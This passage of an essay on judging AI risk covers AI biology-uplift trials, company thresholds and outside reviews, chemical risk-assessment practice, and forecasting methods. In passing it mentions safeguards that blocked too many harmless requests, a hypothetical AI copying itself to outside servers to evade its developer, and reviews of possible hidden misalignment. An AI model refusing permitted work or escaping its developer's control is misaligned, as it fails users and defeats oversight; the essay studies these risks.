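That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. The success rate among all 56 was 21%. The models often gave bad advice, so a lack of practical skill wasn't the only obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

The 41% figure may be too high for novices in general, because the people who chose the right pieces may also have been better at the rest of the work. Most people with the right pieces and method still failed. But the analysis makes it harder to treat the 2025 result as a lasting fact about novices.

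In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, also SecureBio scientists, question whether inexperience protects anyone and argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on it as a safeguard. The trial offers some support for their argument. Its designers expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. However, few participants completed the other two core tasks, which counts against the argument.

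AI helps novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. Someone who read only that study would be far more worried than someone who read only the laboratory trial. Neither study measures the chance of an attack, which also depends on who wants to carry one out and whether they can get the materials.

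Reassuring claims can rest on weak evidence too. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection tested whether its new model, Beam, gave novices more help than the Chinese model Kimi K3 in writing a plan to reconstruct a virus. Nobody carried out the plans in a laboratory. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection says that because the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, it could conclude only that neither model offered novices material uplift. But a small sample is weak evidence for a claim as strong as "no material uplift". Comparing two AI models also doesn't show how either compares with a search engine, and the experiments of 2023 had the same problem.

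### From novices to experts

Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* were more concerned about skilled people than novices. A trained biologist can ask better questions and is more likely to notice a wrong answer. The trial of 153 novices provides little evidence about what such a person could do with AI.

Anthropic has tested this on a small scale. In April 2026 it published results for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. Biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons had up to 16 hours to write a complete plan for making a difficult virus. Graders checked each plan for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also reports that the Mythos group did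 significantly better than a group with only the internet.

The groups had six to 12 people each, so the exact figures mean little. In an earlier trial, people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, though they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Nobody produced a complete plan, and all but two of the plans had at least four critical failures. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable. It also points out that even an expert would find it hard to carry out a perfect plan.

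More than a dozen specialists also tried to get dangerous help from Mythos Preview. They rated it on a scale from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts in the world could provide. The median rating was 2, meaning it would save an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. The specialists complained that it tended to suggest overcomplicated methods and stated guesses as confidently as established facts. So experts seem to get some uplift, mostly in speed and breadth, but these tests don't show that AI can replace their judgment.

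Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the higher one if it can significantly help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. Anthropic's later decisions show how hard it is to tell whether a model has crossed them.

| Model | Known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Safeguards on | Judged below the threshold |
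| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Treated as above it | Judged below it, but much less clearly |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Treated as above it | Treated as below it |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Judged above it | Judged below it, with some uncertainty |

The June decision on known weapons was still partly a precaution. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article about the release, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop such weapons. As with Opus 4 a year earlier, the company was acting on a possibility it could neither confirm nor rule out. But its test results had become more alarming, and it now thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

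The higher threshold has also changed. In April Anthropic admitted that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave expert teams "significant help", because they made people more productive in general. It said this wasn't the danger it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new weapons among the changes to its policy. Correcting a badly worded rule is reasonable, but when a company rewrites a limit that its products have arguably reached, outsiders need some way to check that the new limit still covers the same danger.

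MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the September decision from outside Anthropic and found that the company's conclusion depended heavily on tests with human participants. It called for larger tests and independent assessment. If those tests were as small as the ones in April, a few unusually able or unlucky participants could have changed the result.

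Evidence from actual users is harder to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, a physician's newsletter article, says that the company blocked them voluntarily and that no law required it to. The cases fit the view that trained people are the greater concern. But much of this research can serve either medicine or weapons, so the cases alone don't show what the scientists intended. They also don't show how much the scientists could have done without Claude.

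By then Anthropic had also learned that its precautions were stopping too many harmless requests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August the company therefore cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, but continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Claude Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic had found that it could guard against much the same danger with fewer refusals, without deciding that Mythos 5 itself was any less dangerous. In November, Anthropic offered the public a version with biology safeguards and let organisations doing biomedical research apply for the version without them (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

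Anthropic can loosen or tighten these safeguards because it controls access to its models. Righetti thinks this makes it tolerable to release a model and run a thorough trial afterwards, as long as misuse in the meantime is unlikely. The 2023 dispute was about models that anyone can download. His argument doesn't apply to those, because a company can't recall them if a later trial shows they are dangerous.

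## Which practices keep caution and belief apart?

Chemical regulators had to keep caution apart from belief long before AI companies did, because everyday doses of most poisons do too little harm to measure directly. After disputes over saccharin, asbestos and other substances, a National Research Council committee published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book. The committee's chairman, Reuel Stallones, had explained the swine flu programme with a table that left out the probability of a pandemic.

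The committee's main advice was to keep "a clear conceptual distinction" between assessing a risk and considering what to do about it (quoted in the National Academies' *Issues in Risk Assessment*, 1993). Assessors work out whether a substance is harmful, how the harm depends on the dose and how much of it people are exposed to. Managers then weigh the result against costs, law and politics. The committee did not want to move the two jobs into separate agencies, because it thought the basic problem was incomplete data, which reorganisation would not fix.

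### Small margins multiply

Three years later, in *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser complained that caution was still getting into the assessments. The heads of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) usually saw only a "plausible upper bound" on a cancer risk, which the true risk was almost certain not to exceed, and rarely a best estimate. To reach that bound, assessors often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. They calculated the highest individual risk for someone who spends a whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot, and they counted benign tumours in laboratory animals along with malignant ones.

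The effects of these choices multiply, even though each may look prudent by itself. If a risk is the product of three inputs and an assessor doubles each one for safety, the estimate is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times too high, and with five inputs it is 32 times too high. For one dry-cleaning fluid, analysts tried only two plausible values for each of three inputs, and the highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest.

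The same thing can happen in an estimate of AI risk. Suppose an assessor multiplies three probabilities to find the chance that someone uses a model in a serious attack.

| Input | Best estimate | Each doubled | Each halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is capable enough to help | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| If so, someone dangerous tries to use it | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| If so, the safeguards fail | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
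| Chance of an attack | 0.5% | 4% | 0.06% |

If a precaution is worth taking when the risk is above 1%, doubling the inputs reverses the decision. An assessor at a company that wants to release the model could just as easily halve each input and get a figure eight times too low. In both cases, someone who receives only the final number can't tell that the inputs were changed.

Always using the worst estimate can even lead people to choose the more dangerous option. In an example from Nichols and Zeckhauser, each year of exposure to chemical A gives cancer to 1 person in 10,000. Chemical B is probably harmless, but has a 5% chance of giving cancer to 1 in 1,000. B's worst case is ten times A's risk, but its expected risk is 1 in 20,000, half of A's.

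### Assessors still have to choose

Rudner and Steele would reply that assessors can't leave their values out. In an example from Nichols and Zeckhauser, an assessor applying a mouse study to people can scale the dose by body weight or by surface area. Scaling by surface area makes the estimated risk about 13 times higher, and the data give little reason to prefer either method. The assessor has to choose one, and may well think about which mistake would be worse.

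The Red Book committee anticipated this problem and, according to the National Academies, suggested that agencies settle such choices in advance with a general policy, allowing exceptions only for scientific reasons. An assessor who wants to ban a particular chemical then can't pick the method that makes it look worst. But a uniform rule can still treat substances unequally. If the rule is to use results from the most sensitive species tested, a chemical tested on five species will tend to look more dangerous than one tested on two.

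Nichols and Zeckhauser would have assessors report the rival estimates with a probability for each, and base the decision on the average. If one set of assumptions gives a cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 and has a 90% chance of being right, and another gives 1 in 10,000 and has a 10% chance, the expected risk is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 in 100,000.

That is about a fifth of the upper bound and almost twice the most likely figure. Assessors still use judgment to decide which assumptions to include and how probable each is, but others can now see and dispute those judgments. If society dreads death from cancer more than other deaths, managers can give each cancer death more weight without changing its probability.

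The advice has proved hard to follow. The Mercatus Center (2012) found that assessment and management had become increasingly hard to separate, with policy choices built into the assessments. People disagree about whether the result is too much caution. In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US workplace safety agency disputes the view in Congress that risk experts are overcautious.

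Official estimates can leave harms out. When the EPA tightened its limit on lead in petrol in 1985, its estimate of heart disease among adults covered only white men aged 40 to 59, because the best data were about them. Critics of the new limit worried that refiners would replace the lead with benzene, which causes cancer. The EPA had extrapolated its benzene estimate from workers exposed to more than 1,000 times the usual concentration. The heart disease estimate was therefore biased low and the benzene estimate biased high, so comparing them understated the harm from lead relative to the harm from benzene.

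### Deciding before the results

An AI company can decide before a test which result will trigger a precaution. This stops it from choosing a threshold to suit the score. It also lets the company build a safety margin into the threshold, where everyone can see it. Suppose a model would be dangerous if it scored 40 on some test, and the test can be wrong by 10 points. The company can promise to act at 30. Because the threshold already includes the margin, the company has no reason to add it again by exaggerating the score.

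In 1976, Russell Alexander asked what evidence would stop the government from vaccinating everyone. AI companies have gone further than those officials did by setting thresholds, but they have sometimes changed them. Anthropic revised its thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological weapons before its August 2026 risk report. A company that revises a threshold could make the change easier to judge by testing its current models against both the old and the new wording.

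People can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. Still, the threshold has a weakness if a company and an outside reviewer with extensive access could reach different answers about whether it has been crossed.

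Forecasts registered before the results are harder to adjust in hindsight. The forecasters who predicted the results of the 2025 laboratory trial can't now claim to have expected so few successes. Registration also keeps failed forecasts on the record. But it works only for questions that get an answer, so it can't show whether a researcher's p(doom) is inflated.

### Who makes the forecast

An organisation can also give the forecasting to people who don't campaign for the precaution or sell the product. They have less to gain from a particular answer, and they haven't spent years collecting arguments for one side. The debating experiments suggest that this should help, since being randomly assigned a side was enough to change people's beliefs.

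A separate team may still share the advocates' outlook. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that the forecasting community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, and suspect that people with a high p(doom) are more likely to take up forecasting. Their evidence for this is thin, and in the 2022 tournament the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%. It would still be sensible to ask a team's members what they believed before they joined. The Red Book committee's doubt about reorganisation also applies here, because a new team has no more data on extinction than the old one.

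Another method is to bring together people who disagree. The organisers of the 2022 tournament paid participants for persuading others, but reported that few changed their minds. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

Structured disagreement can still be useful if each side has to say what would change its mind. In a small study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the concerned group put the risk at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Suppose two people with those estimates consider whether, before 2030, an AI system will copy itself to outside servers and evade its developer for a month.

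| | Concerned person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 60% | 5% |
| p(doom) if it happens | 28% | 1% |
| p(doom) if it doesn't | 8% | 0.07% |

Each person's answers average out to their current p(doom), as Carlsmith's rule requires. The two would still be far apart in 2030 in either case, but each has committed to a large change in one of the cases, and an observer can check whether they make it. A participant who gives the same p(doom) in every imaginable case shows that the number doesn't depend on anything likely to happen soon.

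### Does keeping score help with rare events?

Training in how to combine different kinds of evidence and resist common biases has improved forecasts in fields such as geopolitics. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but they doubt that any amount of training helps when there is so little evidence to combine. They also think scoring forecasts can't expose a forecaster who exaggerates very small risks.

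In one thought experiment, two forecasters answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. Their average scores differ only slightly, because their answers differ on only 1% of the questions. Telling them apart with confidence would take about a trillion questions under the squared-error rule, and about a hundred million under the logarithmic rule, which penalises a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened.

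A researcher could detect this kind of exaggeration by looking only at the questions where the second forecaster said 1%. The true probabilities for those questions average 0.5%, so 2,000 such forecasts imply 20 events, but only about 10 would be expected to occur. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that the exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable" is therefore right only about total scores. Bickel and Kim used much the same method to show that The Weather Channel's 20% forecasts were inflated. However, the method needs a large collection of unlikely events, and a person who is calibrated about rare storms or bankruptcies may not be calibrated about extinction.

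The logarithmic rule also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who are unsure of a small risk will therefore report the higher end of their range. As they admit in a note, the rule rewards reporting the average of the range, which can lie well above its middle. Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend that average, so a forecaster who reports it hasn't inflated the risk.

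Some researchers avoid the long wait for outcomes by rewarding forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. This "reciprocal scoring" worked as well as ordinary scoring for forecasts of the effects of COVID-19 policies. It may work less well for AI risk because the 2022 tournament has published its medians, which forecasters can repeat to match the others.

### Publishing more than one number

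The researcher who told a minister there was a "44% chance" of powerful AI before 2029 could have avoided the mistake by saying that she gives it a 25% chance but 44% of her attention. Stating both numbers takes almost no effort, but it depends on people repeating the right one. For example, the AI 2027 forecasters published their medians, but many readers remembered the title instead.

She could also tell him how much evidence lies behind the 25%. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes asking experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen, and separately how strong the evidence is that it won't. Whatever remains out of 100% is ignorance. One expert might answer 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance. Another might answer 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. If asked for a single probability, both may say 25%, because each rates the evidence against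 as three times as strong as the evidence for.

A minister would want to know which expert he was talking to. If it was the second, money might be better spent on research than on an expensive precaution. But if he has to decide today, he can't work out what to do from the three figures, and he will probably fall back on the 25% or on something like Elkin's worst-case rule.

### A low risk that nobody could confirm

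METR's review of another part of Anthropic's August 2026 report shows why the strength of the evidence matters. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, partly because the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, severe unknown misalignment was very unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit some of the harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

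These statements are consistent partly because they concern different events. A misaligned model causes a catastrophe only if it is also capable enough. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and a 5% chance that it could cause a catastrophe if it were. The risk of catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.05 = 1%, even though she is far from ruling out misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic mainly for this kind of reason, relying more on the limits of the models' abilities than on safeguards or alignment training.

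A best guess also needs less support than a confident conclusion. The reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose a reviewer begins with a 5% credence that the risk is high, and thinks the company's methods would produce a verdict of "low" 70% of the time even then. If they always produce that verdict when the risk really is low, reading it should reduce her credence only to

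(0.05 × 0.7)/(0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95) = 3.6%.

She still thinks the risk is probably low, but she thought so before she opened the report.

If the next model has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe when misaligned, and the reviewer still can't put the chance of misalignment below 20%, the risk rises from 1% to 10%. A company that had heard only "METR agrees that the risk is low" would have no warning of this increase. Hearing only "far from adequate" might have led the company to stop using a model that was probably safe enough.

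A review like this depends on what the reviewers may see and publish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review. It removed nothing, and they kept their conclusions. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers have to take much of METR's judgment on trust.

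Outside review can still make a company reconsider. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim of "very low" risk from automated research, and METR expected Anthropic to change the public version. But reviewers still lack some of the methods they need. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that nobody has settled how to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control. She also worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature while companies don't make claims precise enough to check.

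### Policy without probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore probability estimates for extinction and similar risks from AI because the estimates are too uncertain. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones. Forecasters of AI extinction have no comparable record or theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor call their probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, but they argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of a number it can't justify to them. They think governments should instead choose policies that help across a range of possible risks, even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

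Some policies do pass this test. Let C be a policy's cost, B its benefits apart from preventing the catastrophe, L the loss from the catastrophe, and e the share of the risk that the policy removes. The policy is worth adopting when

p > (C − B)/(eL).

If B is at least as large as C, the policy is worth adopting at any probability of catastrophe, so a government needs a forecast only when B is smaller than C. The figures in the table are invented, and the catastrophe is set at a loss of 10,000 units.

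| Policy | Cost | Other benefits | Share of risk removed | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect hospitals and power grids from hackers | 5 | 6 | 2% | None |
| Require safety tests before release | 6 | 1 | 10% | 0.5% |
| Limit the size of new models | 100 | 0 | 20% | 5% |

At the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, only the first policy is worth adopting. At the AI experts' median of 3%, the first two are. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, which would justify all three. A government that adopts only the first has therefore acted as if the risk were below 0.5%, even if no one in it has stated a probability.

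Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that limits on AI development would make a catastrophe more likely. Then e would be negative, and no probability, however high, would justify the limits. But that claim is also a forecast about something that has never happened. One reader of their essay asked how they could be confident in it if forecasts in this field are so unreliable, and whether policies should also have to do well if the risk is high.

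Another reader pointed out that the p in the formula has to be the risk without the policy. The chance that an asteroid destroys humanity is low partly because people would try to deflect it, so the low chance is not a reason to cancel the deflection programme. For AI, the risk without the policy is hard to define because companies already try to make their products controllable for commercial reasons.

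The better defence of the proposal is political. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, and a government can reasonably refuse to impose a burdensome limit because of a disputed 3% risk estimate. In refusing, it sets a high threshold for action, but this gives it no reason to tell the public, who will bear the risk if the estimate is right, that the risk is negligible.
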